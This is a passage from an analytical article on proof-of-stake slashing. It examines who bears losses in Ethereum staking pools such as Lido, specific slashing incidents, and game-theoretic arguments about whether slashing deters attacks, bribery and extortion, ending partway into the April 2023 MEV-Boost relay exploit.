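Operators left Geth in January 2024 after publicity made a remote danger look urgent and put large companies under pressure to explain their choice of software. They weren't reacting to losses of their own. The bug had cost Nethermind's users money, yet Nethermind gained users. The penalty rules hadn't changed that month.

Penalties were still relevant, since potential losses were the campaign's main argument. But the much-quoted loss of 90% over 40 days matches the inactivity leak, which drains stake slowly, and not a slashing, which would take the correlation penalty in one step. So even operators who switched only to protect their stake may not have been thinking about slashing.

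Coinbase's decision fits either explanation, because an exchange that stakes its customers' money has to worry about both their losses and their opinion of it, and these concerns are hard to separate. Blockworks described the company as looking for ways to address concerns about client diversity after the outage.

Consensus clients are a useful comparison because a shared fault in one of them carries the same penalties. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) tracked proposers that used one relay, a service that passes them ready-made blocks. During 2025, the share of slots whose proposers used only Lighthouse rose from 26% to 39%, while the share for Prysm fell from 28% to 15%. The share for setups designed to use several clients barely grew, from 21% to 22%. Lighthouse and Prysm began the year with similar shares and ended it far apart, the opposite of what fear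 of shared losses should produce.

The Prysm fault did not visibly change this. Prysm's developers worried that operators had switched to Lighthouse, and cited an estimate that it might now run more than 56% of the network. Data Always found no meaningful rise in Lighthouse's use over the two weeks around the fault. Data from one relay covers only some of the network's validators, so neither figure establishes Lighthouse's true share.

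Diversifying also takes time and can introduce new mistakes. Besu's developers ran five consensus clients on Holesky but decided to cut back to two, because maintaining five configurations took too much time when something went wrong. ChainSafe, whose Holesky validators had all used Geth, drew the opposite conclusion from the same incident. It planned to spread them equally over five execution clients so that it would have a backup and could recover faster. The coins it had lost were worthless, so its reason wasn't financial.

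A few operators on the main network now go further. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* reports that Serenita runs five execution clients, and that RockLogic, which runs validators for the staking pool Lido, uses five execution clients and six consensus clients. LambdaClass develops one of the five, so it had reason to pick these examples. Serenita also makes Vero, a program that compares the answers of several clients and votes only when enough agree. RockLogic described its setup in a published case study on its work for Lido, which suggests that client diversity also helps operators win customers.

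## Who bears the loss in staking pools

An operator that runs validators for other people controls the signing keys, but its depositors own most of the stake. The operator keeps any money it saves on staff, testing or spare equipment, while the depositors bear most of the loss from a slashing.

The gap is especially wide at Lido, Ethereum's largest staking pool. In *Future of the Curated Module*, a discussion on Lido's forum, an analyst put its average professional operator at 6,909 validators, or about 221,000 ETH. With staking rewards of 2.85% a year and a fee of 3.5% of those rewards, such an operator earns about 220 ETH a year. The analyst estimated that if Ethereum slashed all of the operator's validators together, the pool would lose 5,428 ETH, including missed rewards, which is almost 25 years of the operator's fees.

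### Three ways to divide a loss

Suppose an operator runs validators with 10,000 coins and makes a mistake that costs 20 of them. On a Cosmos network, where losses fall in proportion to stake, an operator that owns 500 of the coins loses 1 and its delegators lose 19. People who chose other validators lose nothing. (Double-signing on the Cosmos Hub would actually cost 500 coins, but using the same loss throughout makes the arrangements easier to compare.)

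Lido's depositors don't choose an operator. They receive stETH, a token representing a share of the whole pool, and ChainSecurity's *Lido* explains that everyone's balance rises with rewards and falls with slashings. The pool holds roughly 9 million ETH, so a loss of 20 ETH barely changes any depositor's balance. Until July 2026, the companies Lido vets as "curated" operators posted no deposit of their own.

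The third arrangement requires operators to post a bond, which covers losses before depositors lose anything. Rocket Pool, another Ethereum pool, uses bonds, and so does Lido's Community Staking Module, which anyone can join as an operator. The table assumes a bond of 12 coins and no voluntary repayment.

| Arrangement | Operator loses | Depositors lose in total | Loss for a depositor with 100 coins |
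|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos delegation | 1 | 19 | 0.2 with this validator, otherwise nothing |
| Pool without a bond | 0 | 20 | 0.0002 |
| Pool with a bond | 12 | 8 | 0.0001 |

Cosmos delegators have the most reason to choose validators carefully. In a pool, the time a depositor spends investigating operators could be worth more than the money it saves, so someone else has to supervise the operators.

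Lido's *Penalties* describes how the Community Staking Module recovers losses from operators. When a validator leaves, Lido compares its final balance with the 32 ETH that went in and takes any shortfall from the operator's bond. The bond is in stETH, and Lido destroys the amount it takes. If the pool has lost 20 ETH and Lido destroys 20 stETH, each remaining token still has the same amount of ETH behind it. If the bond is too small, Lido takes all of it and writes off the rest of the shortfall, because it doesn't expect the operator to pay.

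Bonds also protect against theft, since an operator can divert some of the income from the blocks it proposes. Rocket Pool's *RPIP-42* therefore gives operators with a small total bond less borrowed stake per unit of bond. It also requires enough bond behind every validator to guard against slashing and abandonment, however many validators the operator has.

Early estimates of the necessary bond were fairly large. Lido cited an assessment that 2 ETH per validator would cover direct losses in a realistic scenario, and 4 ETH would also cover most missed profits. Rocket Pool's *Bond Curves* cited a Lido estimate of 3.79 ETH. *Risk assessment for community staking* (2024) suggested 2.4 ETH for an operator's first validator and 1.3 ETH for each additional one.

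All these figures predate the Pectra upgrade, except possibly the one Rocket Pool cites, which is undated. Pectra cut the penalty for a 32 ETH validator slashed on its own to about 0.06 ETH. A 1.3 ETH bond would now cover more than 20 times that amount, but the correlation penalty would use up the bond if the network slashed about 1.3% of all stake in the same period.

Ethereum has since slashed six validators belonging to one operator in the Community Staking Module. *Minor CSM Operator Slashing* put the initial penalties at less than 0.047 ETH and the expected total at less than 1 ETH. The operator's bond was large enough to cover the full loss. Lido's rewards normally vary by 0.3 to 2 ETH from day to day, so depositors would hardly have noticed the loss even without a bond.

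### RockLogic, April 2023

Ethereum slashed 11 validators run by RockLogic, one of Lido's curated operators, in April 2023 because of a fault in the part of Prysm that manages validators' keys. Lido's curated operators had posted no bonds. Lido's *April Slashing Incident* called the cost to depositors relatively minor. The total was probably around 13 ETH. Under the rules of the time, each validator would have lost 1 ETH at once and, judging by a similar case that October, about 0.15 ETH more in later penalties and missed rewards.

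Lido repaid its depositors from a reserve fund. Holders of its governance token approved this with 55.2 million votes in favor and fewer than 27 votes against, according to Lido's *RockLogic Slashing Incident Staker Compensation* (2023). RockLogic did not pay for the loss, but the token holders capped the number of validators it could run at 5,800, slightly more than it was running at the time.

In August, they voted on when to lift the limit. Lido had drawn up a range of possible responses to a slashing, from doing nothing to permanently expelling the operator. By then Prysm had a fix and RockLogic had improved its equipment and procedures. Even so, 97.5% of the vote was for keeping the limit until one of the next group of operators had grown to about RockLogic's size, and only 2.4% was for lifting it immediately.

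The limit may have cost RockLogic more than the slashing cost Lido. Operators then received 5% of rewards, so at a reward rate of 2.85%, RockLogic would have lost about 46 ETH a year in fees for every 1,000 validators it had to forgo. Its lost profit would have been smaller, since running those validators would also have cost money.

RockLogic did pay for its next accident, an outage in June 2023 with no reported slashing. RockLogic (2023) calculated about 1.08 ETH in penalties and 1 ETH in missed rewards. The company repaid in stETH instead of ETH. Lido's software could not process stETH repayments automatically, so token holders had to vote again to complete the repayment.

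### Launchnodes, October 2023

On 11 October 2023, a private network connection failed at the main data center of Launchnodes, which ran 2,582 validators for Lido. Launchnodes staff could still reach the servers but not the validator software running on them. After an hour, they decided to start spare machines in a second data center.

Launchnodes tried to disable the original machines first by detaching the storage that their execution client, Besu, needed. It expected this to stop the validators from voting even if the connection came back, but both sets of machines were soon sending votes to the same Web3Signer, the shared signing program. Lido's *Post Mortem* found that Launchnodes had neither turned on Web3Signer's slashing-protection database nor blocked the original machines from using the program.

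Launchnodes had kept the signing program separate from its validators so that staff could use the program as a "kill switch" when they couldn't reach the validators. They could have prevented the slashings by shutting the program down before starting the spare machines, but they connected the spare machines to it instead. Ethereum slashed 20 validators within about two minutes.

The projected loss was 28.7 ETH, of which 20 ETH was the initial penalty. The slashed validators would lose another 3.1 ETH in later penalties and missed rewards. The remaining 5.6 ETH came from taking all the other validators offline overnight. Launchnodes destroyed the original setup, installed a new signing program with the database switched on, and brought validators back in batches, starting with ten.

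At 09:48 the next morning, Launchnodes paid Lido 25.663 ETH, about two hours before Lido updated its depositors' balances, so their rewards that day did not fall. It promised to repay the rest as the penalties accumulated. Based on the vote rewards in Lido's report, a 5% fee on 2,582 validators would have brought in about 108 ETH a year, so the accident cost Launchnodes roughly three months of fees.

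Lido also had a reserve of 6,230 stETH, worth $9.5 million, according to Today in the Markets (2023). The reserve does not pay out automatically, because nobody knows the full loss at the time of a slashing. On the evening of the accident, Launchnodes lowered its limit so that Lido would assign it no more stake. It continued as an operator for Lido. Launchnodes (2026) reported another data-center outage in February 2026, caused by a bug in the provider's network equipment.

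Under today's rules, slashing the same 20 validators would cost only about 3.2 ETH, including missed rewards. The overnight shutdown would cost more, but it would still make sense because the fault could have spread to the other 2,562 validators.

### Repayment without slashing

Lido's operators also repay losses from downtime. The operator that repaid 0.9778 ETH after its Geth database failed in April 2026 had another outage on 2 May, after someone shut down one of its servers by mistake. *Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident* reports that recovery took more than nine hours, partly because the system that held the validator keys was temporarily unavailable. The operator repaid another 0.825 ETH. After a disk failure on 19 April, a different operator promised to repay 1.224 ETH in missed rewards, according to SenseiNode (2026).

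Spread over Lido's 9 million ETH, these losses were far too small for depositors to notice. The operators still had reason to cover them, because Lido expected it and could limit or remove their stake. For small accidents, the threat of losing business seems to work without a slashing penalty or even a bond.

### Does repayment weaken the penalty?

Slashing is probably more effective when the operator repays depositors. Ethereum takes the depositors' coins, but repayment shifts the loss to the company that could have prevented the fault. After paying for 20 slashings, Launchnodes had a strong reason to switch on its database.

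Payment from a common fund protected depositors in RockLogic's case but left the operator's money untouched. Only the limit on RockLogic's growth gave it a financial reason to be more careful. Insurance creates the same problem unless the insurer charges careless operators more or makes them pay part of each claim.

Voluntary repayment also becomes less likely as the loss grows. A company that expects to earn fees from Lido for years will pay three months' worth of those fees to stay, but it has little reason to pay 25 years' worth and may not have the money. *Future of the Curated Module* noted that no available insurance or operator guarantee covered slashings on that scale.

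### Lido's professional operators post bonds

In July 2026, Lido launched a new version of its curated system that requires operators to post bonds. *Future of the Curated Module*, the original proposal by Lido's contributors, says that relying on reputation had worked well for more than five years but gave depositors no measurable protection. The new system uses bonds in addition to reputation. Token holders approved the design, which is set out in Lido's *LIP-33* (2026). The Defiant's *Lido Unveils Curated Module v2 in Ethereum Staking Overhaul* (2026) reported that all 34 curated operators were expected to move to the new system. The old system was due to close around early 2027, so some stake would remain without a bond until then.

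The new system uses only the large validators that Pectra made possible. The analyst estimated that the slashing of one with the full 2,048 ETH would cost the pool about 11 ETH:

3.62 (missed votes) + 0.50 (initial penalty) + 0.37 (correlation penalty) + 6.47 (missed rewards) = 10.96 ETH.

Lido set the bond for an operator's first validator at 11 ETH to cover this. Lido's *Bond & Key Management* lists test-network bonds of 0.1 ETH for each of the next 17 validators and 0.7 ETH for each one after that. At those rates, an average operator with 108 large validators would post about 76 ETH, which is a third of its yearly fees but only 0.03% of the stake it manages.

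A bond of this size would cover six slashings of one full validator each, or about two and a half days with every validator offline. If Launchnodes' accident happened again with 20 full validators, the loss would be 359 ETH, and the bond would cover about a fifth of it. If the network slashed the operator's entire stake, the bond would cover 1.4% of the loss. The bond therefore gives operators a direct reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but depositors still bear most of a large loss.

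After a slashing, a committee calculates the loss and proposes a deduction, which token holders can block. Under Lido's rules for curated operators, the committee can also report other offences, such as diverting rewards, and in those cases an operator whose bond is too small owes the difference as a debt. In the forum discussion, one participant asked whether a bond was meant to cap an operator's liability or exist alongside wider legal obligations. The answer matters a lot to an operator that manages 221,000 ETH and has posted a bond of 76 ETH.

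### Do depositors choose careful operators?

Delegators who choose their own validator could discipline careless operators by moving their stake. The best recent evidence is *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 2,060 Solana validators from December 2024 to March 2026. It measured how often a validator's stake and number of delegators grew after the validator changed its commission or went offline, and compared validators with different characteristics.

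Membership of well-known programs made the biggest difference to whether a validator gained stake over the period. A typical validator outside these programs and the main hosting cities had a 29% chance of gaining stake. Approval by the Solana Foundation's delegation program raised this chance by 32 percentage points. Using Jito, a system that lets validators earn extra income from the ordering of payments, raised it by 21 points.

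Approval is partly a sign of quality, because the Foundation sets performance requirements. The Foundation also matches some of the stake that approved validators receive, so part of their growth comes from the Foundation's own money. But approval also raised the chance of attracting more delegators by 25 percentage points, which suggests that other people follow the Foundation's choices.

The next table gives the change in a validator's chance of growth, in percentage points. An epoch on Solana lasts about two days.

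| Event | Stake, after 1 epoch | Stake, after 20 epochs | Delegators, after 1 epoch | Delegators, after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission increase | −20 | −19 | −14 | −23 |
| Commission cut | +19 | +22 | −2 | +24 |
| Outage that continued | −13 | −6 | −10 | −12 |
| Outage followed by recovery | +7 | +16 | −4 | +5 |

Delegators punish outages, but price changes have larger and longer-lasting effects. The gains after a recovery are less meaningful because the 20-epoch results include only validators that had one outage and then ran without trouble for the whole period. Those validators were probably better to begin with.

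Many delegators also seem not to watch their validators' commissions. Sokoto and colleagues found 309 validators that had switched between commissions of 0% and 100%, the latter taking all the voting rewards. Two had done so more than 170 times each. A validator can attract delegators by charging no commission and then keep their voting rewards until they notice the change.

These results don't show how delegators react to slashing, because Solana has no automatic slashing. When a validator there goes offline, its delegators lose some rewards but none of their stake. Delegators might watch more closely if they could lose 5% of their stake, as they can on the Cosmos Hub. But they would see far fewer slashings than outages or price changes, and would have little to help them choose between operators that had never been slashed.

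No published study seems to examine withdrawals after a slashing. The closest evidence comes from the Persistence dispute, in which Stakin estimated how slowly delegators notice that their validator has stopped earning. Stakin was arguing for a refund, but its estimate is consistent with delegators' inattention on Solana.

Depositors may instead respond to the risk by not staking at all. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (Oderbolz, Marosvölgyi and Hafner, 2024) compared seven blockchains and found that those with severe slashing tended to have a smaller share of their coins staked. This is weak evidence about the effect of slashing, because the networks differ in many other ways and the comparison counts Solana among those that confiscate stake, although it had no automatic penalty.

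### Does slashing favor large operators?

Large operators can spread the cost of monitoring and spare equipment over thousands of validators, and they can repay losses from a mistake out of their fees. A solo staker bears the whole loss. Before Pectra, a slashing cost a solo staker with one validator more than 3% of the stake, or over a year of rewards at today's rate. A cautious depositor might reasonably prefer a large operator.

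The recent record supports this preference, since operators with more than 5,000 validators had only one slashing in the two years to June 2026, compared with 62 for solo stakers. But the earlier accidents at Staked and Bitcoin Suisse show that operators took time to gain experience, and a large company can still put a lot of stake at risk at once. *MetaMask Investigates Infrastructure Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that MetaMask began withdrawing its 17,000 validators.

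Stake can become concentrated without slashing. On Solana, the number of active validators fell from 1,397 to 775 during Sokoto and colleagues' study, while about 20 validators held a third of the stake throughout. Running a validator there costs about the same whatever its size, but income grows with stake, and at times up to 45% of validators were losing money. The price of Solana's currency also fell by about 60%. These pressures drove out small operators, even though they faced no risk of slashing.

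Bonds can help or hinder small operators, depending on the rules. Lido (2026) estimates that about 335 operators run validators with 770,000 ETH through its Community Staking Module. Many could never have passed the vetting for Lido's curated group, but their bonds let depositors accept operators with no reputation. In the curated group, however, newcomers post larger bonds than established companies. At the test-network rates, a newcomer with 20 large validators would need a bond of 30 ETH, while an established operator would need about 14 ETH. *Future of the Curated Module* also proposes giving newcomers a lower fee and half the usual weight when Lido allocates stake.

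Ethereum's correlation penalty is supposed to have the opposite effect by making large failures more expensive. If the network slashed an average Lido operator's whole stake, the pool would lose about 50 ETH per large validator, compared with 11 ETH for one slashed alone. But Lido would spread nearly all of that loss over its 9 million ETH, so each depositor would lose about 0.06%, or eight days of rewards. This gives depositors little reason to look for a pool with smaller operators.

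## The argument that slashing deters attacks

Most slashings so far have punished mistakes, but the designers of slashing also wanted to stop attacks. Their argument is that validators won't split the ledger if they expect to lose more than they gain. Let p be the chance that the network punishes the attackers, L the amount they would then lose, and G their gain from the attack. The attack doesn't pay if

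p × L > G.

Suppose a group of validators could steal $12 billion and has $30 billion of stake to lose. Slashing deters the theft as long as the chance of punishment is above 40%. If the group could steal $40 billion, even certain punishment would not deter it.

For slashing to deter attacks, someone has to detect the offence and the network has to carry out the penalty. Offenders must also have enough at stake and care about losing it. Detection is the easiest condition to meet when the offence is double-signing, because two conflicting signatures prove it. The other conditions are less certain to hold. A hostile government, for example, might accept losing its stake in order to wreck the network.

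### The price of a bribe

Sreeram Kannan and Soubhik Deb apply this argument to bribery in a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*. They imagine an outsider who bribes validators to double-sign, promising each one B₁ if the attack fails and B₂ if it succeeds. The validators have equal stakes and care only about money, and the attack succeeds if a third of them accept. The table shows what a validator ends up with, where S is its stake and R is its normal reward.

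| Network and choice | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No slashing, refuses the bribe | S + R | 0 |
| No slashing, accepts | S + B₁ | B₂ |
| Slashing, refuses the bribe | S + R | S |
| Slashing, accepts | B₁ | B₂ |

The first row has a zero because Kannan and Deb assume that a successful attack makes the network's coin worthless. They chose this assumption to give networks without slashing the best possible case.

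Suppose the stake is $100, the reward $5, B₁ $6 and B₂ $1. Without slashing, a validator that accepts gets $106 instead of $105 if the attack fails, and $1 instead of nothing if it succeeds. Accepting is better either way, so every validator accepts, the attack succeeds, and the outsider pays only the smaller bribe. If the network has 300 validators, the outsider needs 100 of them to split the ledger. Bribing them costs $100 in total, although the network has $30,000 of stake.

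With slashing, a validator that accepts a bribe loses its $100 stake, so the outsider has to offer more than $100. Bribing 100 validators then costs more than $10,000, which is a third of all stake. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) shows more generally that slashing raises the cost of corrupting the network from about zero to a third of the total stake. The network is safe if this cost exceeds the most an attacker could gain.

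That gain is hard to estimate. According to Deb and colleagues, Ethereum's ledger recorded assets worth about $410 billion in June 2023, while its stake was worth $33 billion, a third of which was only $11 billion. They argue that attackers could not take most of the assets, because splitting the ledger is profitable only when someone outside it, such as an exchange paying out dollars or a bridge releasing coins on another blockchain, acts on a payment that later disappears. To reduce the possible gain, they propose rules for how long such services should wait before acting. They would also use slashed stake to compensate insured users.

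The cost of the bribe is uncertain too, because the model assumes that validators own their stake. An average Lido operator manages about 221,000 ETH for depositors but would have a bond of only about 76 ETH under Lido's new rules. Even if it also lost ten years of fees, it would lose about 2,300 ETH in total, or 1% of the stake it controls. A bribe would have to outweigh this loss and the risk of lawsuits or prison, but not the depositors' losses.

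### Is a fall in the coin's price enough?

Some networks without slashing rely on the coin's price to discourage attacks. If validators break the network, the coins they own lose value. Kannan and Deb call this "token toxicity", but argue that it punishes everyone equally. A validator that refuses a bribe to join an attack loses as much from the fall in price as one that accepts, so the loss gives it no reason to refuse.

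The risk of a fall in the coin's price also fails to deter validators from attacks that would have little effect on that price. EigenLayer lets owners of staked ETH use the same stake to secure other services. An attack on one small service would probably hardly move the price of ETH, so without slashing the attackers would lose almost nothing. This argument is sound, though Kannan and Deb had an interest in its conclusion, since both later worked at EigenLabs, the company behind EigenLayer.

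A blog post, *The case against slashing?* (2024), points out that Kannan and Deb omit the fall in price from their calculation for a network with slashing. A successful attack would damage confidence in that network too.

If the coin lost half its value, a validator that had refused the bribe would be left with $50, so the outsider would need to pay only a little more than that after a successful attack. If the coin became worthless, almost any payment would be enough. The outsider would still have to promise more than $105 in case the attack failed, and convince validators that it had the money, but would not have to pay that amount if enough of them accepted. Corrupting the network therefore costs a third of all stake only if the coin keeps its value after the ledger splits.

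According to the same post, few attackers are likely to try without enough stake to succeed. If so, penalties for failed attempts would mostly fall on operators who had made mistakes, as they have on Ethereum.

### Punishing attackers before they can leave

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, ask when a network can punish attackers without harming honest participants. In proof of work, the proposed punishments also hurt honest miners. A fall in Bitcoin's price costs every miner money, and a change to its mining algorithm would make every miner's specialized machines useless. Slashing, which is used in proof of stake, is meant to take money only from the attackers.

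Punishing attackers afterward matters because preparing an attack can be cheap. At a return of 2.85% a year, tying up a third of Ethereum's stake (13.3 million ETH) for a day costs about 1,000 ETH in lost income. Without a penalty, the attackers could then take back everything they had staked.

Slashing works only if honest validators receive proof of who was responsible for an attack before the attackers cash out. The honest validators must then agree on a new version of the ledger in which the attackers have lost their stake. Budish and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee all this in two common situations.

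In one setting, the network has to keep working while an unknown number of validators are offline, and attackers have at least half the resources. Suppose the dishonest half secretly builds its own ledger, as if the honest half had disappeared, and publishes it later. Someone who joins after that sees two ledgers, each apparently written by validators that heard nothing from the other group, and can't tell from the records which group to punish. This result applies to Bitcoin and to proof-of-stake networks that choose the longest chain in a similar way.

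In the other situation, messages can take any length of time to arrive, and attackers have at least a third of the stake. For example, a network fault might split the honest validators into two groups, each with a third of the stake, while the attackers can still communicate with both. If the attackers vote with both groups, each has two-thirds of the stake, so the groups can finalize conflicting payments. If the fault lasts long enough, the attackers can withdraw and sell their stake before anyone compares the ledgers, avoiding both slashing and the fall in the coin's price.

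Ethereum's founders knew early on that a penalty can come too late. Under the Ethereum Foundation's *Slasher* (2014), a cheater lost its reward only if someone recorded its two conflicting signatures on the chain within about 3,000 blocks. That October, the Ethereum Foundation (2014) described how an attacker could start a rival branch from a block so old that the network had already released the attacker's locked money.

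Budish and colleagues also prove that a proof-of-stake network can punish any attackers who have less than two-thirds of the stake, if honest validators stay online and messages always arrive within a known time. Their design makes the wait for withdrawals longer than the longest possible message delay. It also adds a third round of voting to Tendermint's usual two, so that proof of an offence reaches honest validators in time.

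The attackers would lose at least a third of the network's total stake. Attackers who held half the stake could keep a third of their holding, because only some of them need to double-sign. The design can also handle attackers with more than two-thirds of the stake, but then a smaller group of validators can stop the network by refusing to vote.

The longest communication delay between honest validators could be days or weeks, because they can phone one another if the network fails. Ethereum's 27-hour withdrawal wait seems short, but the exit queue gives much better protection against a large attack. A third of the stake would need about 230 days to leave, so nearly all of it would still be staked when people noticed the split.

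Slashing can also limit how often the same attackers strike. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) describes a procedure for removing proven offenders and restarting the network automatically. If attackers hold 55% of the stake and the first removal takes away a third of the total, they are left with 21.7% of the original stake out of the 66.7% that remains. That is slightly less than a third, so they can't split the ledger again. If they began with 60%, they would still have 40% of the remaining stake after the first removal, enough to split the ledger a second time but not a third time.

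This recovery can undo payments that ordinary users thought were final. It can reach back up to twice the longest message delay the network allows for. If that delay is a week, the restart could cancel two weeks of payments.

### When the attackers control the ledger

A slashing penalty takes effect only when validators include it in a finalized block, so strong enough attackers can prevent their own punishment. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) uses this to challenge the whole argument for deterrence.

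According to the usual argument, a validator can't find out whether others will join an attack without first double-signing, which gives everyone the evidence to slash it. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that, in their model, validators can learn whether enough others are willing before anyone signs anything punishable. If too few are willing, they don't attack and no one loses anything. If enough are willing, they finalize two conflicting blocks, keep reports of their offence out of the ledger and withdraw their full stake.

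They prove that no self-interested validator can do better by abandoning this plan while the others follow it. This is true however many of the validators are honest, and even though none of them knows in advance who the others are. It holds even if a validator with a million dollars at stake gains only a dollar from the plan, because the validator expects to keep its stake. In the deterrence condition, p is zero, so a larger L makes no difference.

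Chung and Liu-Zhang extend the result to networks that reward informers. The result also covers rules that punish offenses besides double-signing, provided they never punish an honest validator.

The attackers need enough voting power to finalize any two conflicting blocks by themselves and to choose the transactions in them. If finalizing a block takes two-thirds of the votes, they need about two-thirds of the stake. The theorem is compatible with Budish and colleagues' positive result, which covers attackers with less stake than that. But it contradicts Kannan and Deb's estimate for large groups of attackers, because the estimate assumes that the network will slash the offenders in some surviving version of the ledger.

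The next table applies these results to Ethereum. The powers in the middle column come from *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on ethereum.org.

| Attackers' share of stake | What they can do | Can automatic slashing punish a split? |
|---|---|---|
| Just over a third | Stop blocks from becoming final, or split the ledger if they can also control when messages arrive | Yes, if the evidence arrives before they withdraw |
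| More than half | Also keep chosen transactions out of the chain | Doubtful, since they can exclude the reports |
| Two-thirds | Finalize any block without help | No, if they work together |

The theorem also assumes that the ledger keeps running on schedule and that everyone can withdraw before the game ends. On Ethereum, two-thirds of the stake would take about 15 months to withdraw through the current queue. The attackers would have to keep control throughout, while everyone else could see what they had done. Chung and Liu-Zhang also leave out any fall in the coin's price, which could cost the attackers more than they had gained.

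The theorem shows that a large stake doesn't by itself make a network safe from its own validators. It doesn't predict that they will attack. If everyone else is honest, a validator gains nothing by looking for partners, so honesty is also stable in this model. Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that slashing may still be useful against carelessness.

### Penalties from outside the protocol

If attackers control the ledger, only people outside it can punish them. Those people can use social slashing, the kind of agreed restart that Solana has relied on. Chung and Liu-Zhang think this may be the only effective response to the attack they describe.

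In social slashing, each exchange, business and user decides which version of the ledger to accept when the network restarts. The attackers can continue with their own version, but they can't make anyone buy its coins. In the votes on Cosmos, by contrast, attackers could use their stake to vote against their own punishment.

Ethereum's guide describes several possible penalties. The mildest would force out the attackers' validators but let the attackers keep their money. Validators can join only gradually, so adding enough to double the network's stake would take about 200 days. That would give honest validators time before another attack. A harsher response could destroy all the attackers' stake.

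Both would be difficult to organize. A restart might cancel payments for which exchanges had already paid out dollars. Some honest users would lose money, while others would have profited from the attackers' version and might oppose the change. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* also predicts resistance from people who believe nobody should overrule the code. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite the lack of an accepted authority as a reason to automate recovery where possible.

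Kannan and Deb argue that the threat of social slashing can deter bribery as effectively as automatic slashing does, if validators believe the threat. Proof of double-signing makes it more believable because anyone who joins later can check the signatures. If the community punishes validators for censoring payments, a newcomer has no such proof and can't easily tell whether the accusation was true.

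Stopping the network is similarly hard to punish. a16z crypto's *Accountable liveness* summarizes a proof that no protocol can reliably identify those responsible if attackers control a majority of validators. Even with an honest majority, identifying them requires messages to arrive on time more often than not. Otherwise, a validator's silence could mean either a refusal to vote or a bad connection.

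Other projects may also be tempted to depend on Ethereum's community for a rescue. Blockworks reported that Buterin thought services could safely reuse staked ETH, as EigenLayer does, but warned that this would not be safe if they expected the community to change Ethereum's ledger whenever they got into trouble. These services have to rely on evidence that software can check, or find another way to decide who is at fault.

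### Slashing as a threat against its owner

Slashing also gives thieves a way to extort money. An Ethereum validator's signing key has to stay online because the validator's software uses it every few minutes. A separate withdrawal key controls the stake and can stay offline. A thief who steals only the signing key can't take the stake but can get the validator slashed.

Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, analyse a thief who demands a ransom for not doing so. The most a rational owner would pay is

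highest ransom = loss from slashing − cost of raising the money.

Before the Pectra upgrade, slashing 100 validators would have cost their owner more than 100 ETH. After the upgrade it would cost only about 6 ETH, so the most a thief could demand has fallen by about 94%. Large operators remain more exposed because of the correlation penalty, which alone could exceed 22,000 ETH for an operator the size of MetaMask.

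The owner might refuse to pay, betting that the thief won't carry out the threat, since doing so takes some effort and would no longer earn a ransom. Bhudia and colleagues suggest that a thief might still do it to collect the reward for reporting the offence, or to convince future victims. The reward is now a weak motive, because it is tiny and goes to the block's proposer.

Owners can't escape by withdrawing, because the thief can have the validator slashed while it waits to leave. Paying may not help either, because the thief still has the key and can demand more. Bhudia and colleagues therefore advise owners never to pay unless the payment guarantees they will regain full control of their stake. They also suggest storing keys in separate groups so that one theft can't expose them all.

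One proposal for Ethereum was to lower the fixed penalty and keep the correlation penalty. Small operators would then have less to fear from extortion, while a large attack would still be expensive. The Pectra upgrade later made this change, though mainly for other reasons.

Another remedy would let owners use their withdrawal key to report a theft and cancel the slashing. Bhudia and colleagues reject it because any attacker could then claim that their own key had been stolen.

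## What the record shows about deterrence

No known attack has reversed a block that Ethereum had finalized. Helius found that no slashing incident up to May 2025 had threatened the network as a whole, and later totals don't suggest one. Finalizing a rival ledger would take conflicting votes from validators with about 13 million ETH, the equivalent of more than 400,000 ordinary validators. Ethereum had slashed 573 validators by June 2026, and no reversal seems to have been reported since.

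The record is consistent with successful deterrence, but it could look the same if slashing made no difference. An attacker would first have to control a third of Ethereum's stake, worth about $24 billion at November 2026 prices. The attacker would also risk prison and might have no way to profit from breaking the ledger. Ethereum's proof-of-stake blocks have carried ordinary payments only since September 2022, so there have been only about four years in which an attack could have stolen much.

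Four quiet years tell us little if attacks would be rare anyway. Suppose the chance of an attack in any one year is 1% without slashing and 0.1% with it. The chance of seeing no attack in four years is then

0.99⁴ ≈ 96% without slashing

0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% with slashing,

so a clean record barely favors either view. If a network without slashing could expect a 50% chance of attack each year, the first figure would be 6%, and Ethereum's record would be good evidence that slashing works. A lot therefore depends on what happens to networks that don't slash. For smaller offences there is more direct evidence, because at least one validator broke the rules on purpose and made a fortune.

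### The April 2023 theft

Late on 2 April 2023 (UTC), an Ethereum proposer signed two blocks for the same slot and took more than $20 million from trading bots that specialized in "sandwich" trades. When such a bot detects a large pending purchase, it buys first, then sells immediately after the purchase has pushed up the price. It sends its trades privately to a block builder as a package, so that nobody can carry out one half without the other.

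Proposers who use MEV-Boost accept these ready-made blocks without seeing their contents. A go-between called a relay shows the proposer a summary of the block and reveals the contents only after the proposer signs the summary. *Post mortem* (2023), by Flashbots, which maintains the relay software, explains that this failed because the relay checked the signature but not whether the signed summary was valid. The proposer signed an invalid summary, which the network rejected, but the relay revealed the contents anyway. The proposer then built and signed a second block that broke up the sandwiches and left the bots with terrible trades. In one example from the later trial, a bot gave up $2.3 million in USDC, a coin tied to the dollar, for $8.25 worth of another token.

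A proposer who signs two blocks would normally have to get the second accepted before the first spread through the network. Here the first block was invalid, so the second had no competition.

This was clearly deliberate. The proposer had registered the validator on 16 March, using money routed through a privacy service, and had sent out eight bait transactions to attract the bots. According to CoinDesk's summary of the indictment, the people responsible had created 16 validators and targeted three traders. At the time, a single validator proposed a block about once every two and a half months, so 16 together would have had a turn about every five days.

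Flashbots put the theft at about $20 million, and D'Amato and Neuder (2023), in *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS*, put it at over $20 million. CertiK's *MEV Bot Incident Analysis* gives a total of approximately $25 million from five bots, and the indictment gives the same amount. The estimates may have counted or priced the stolen coins differently, but the difference hardly matters when comparing the theft with the penalty.

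### A profit thousands of times the penalty

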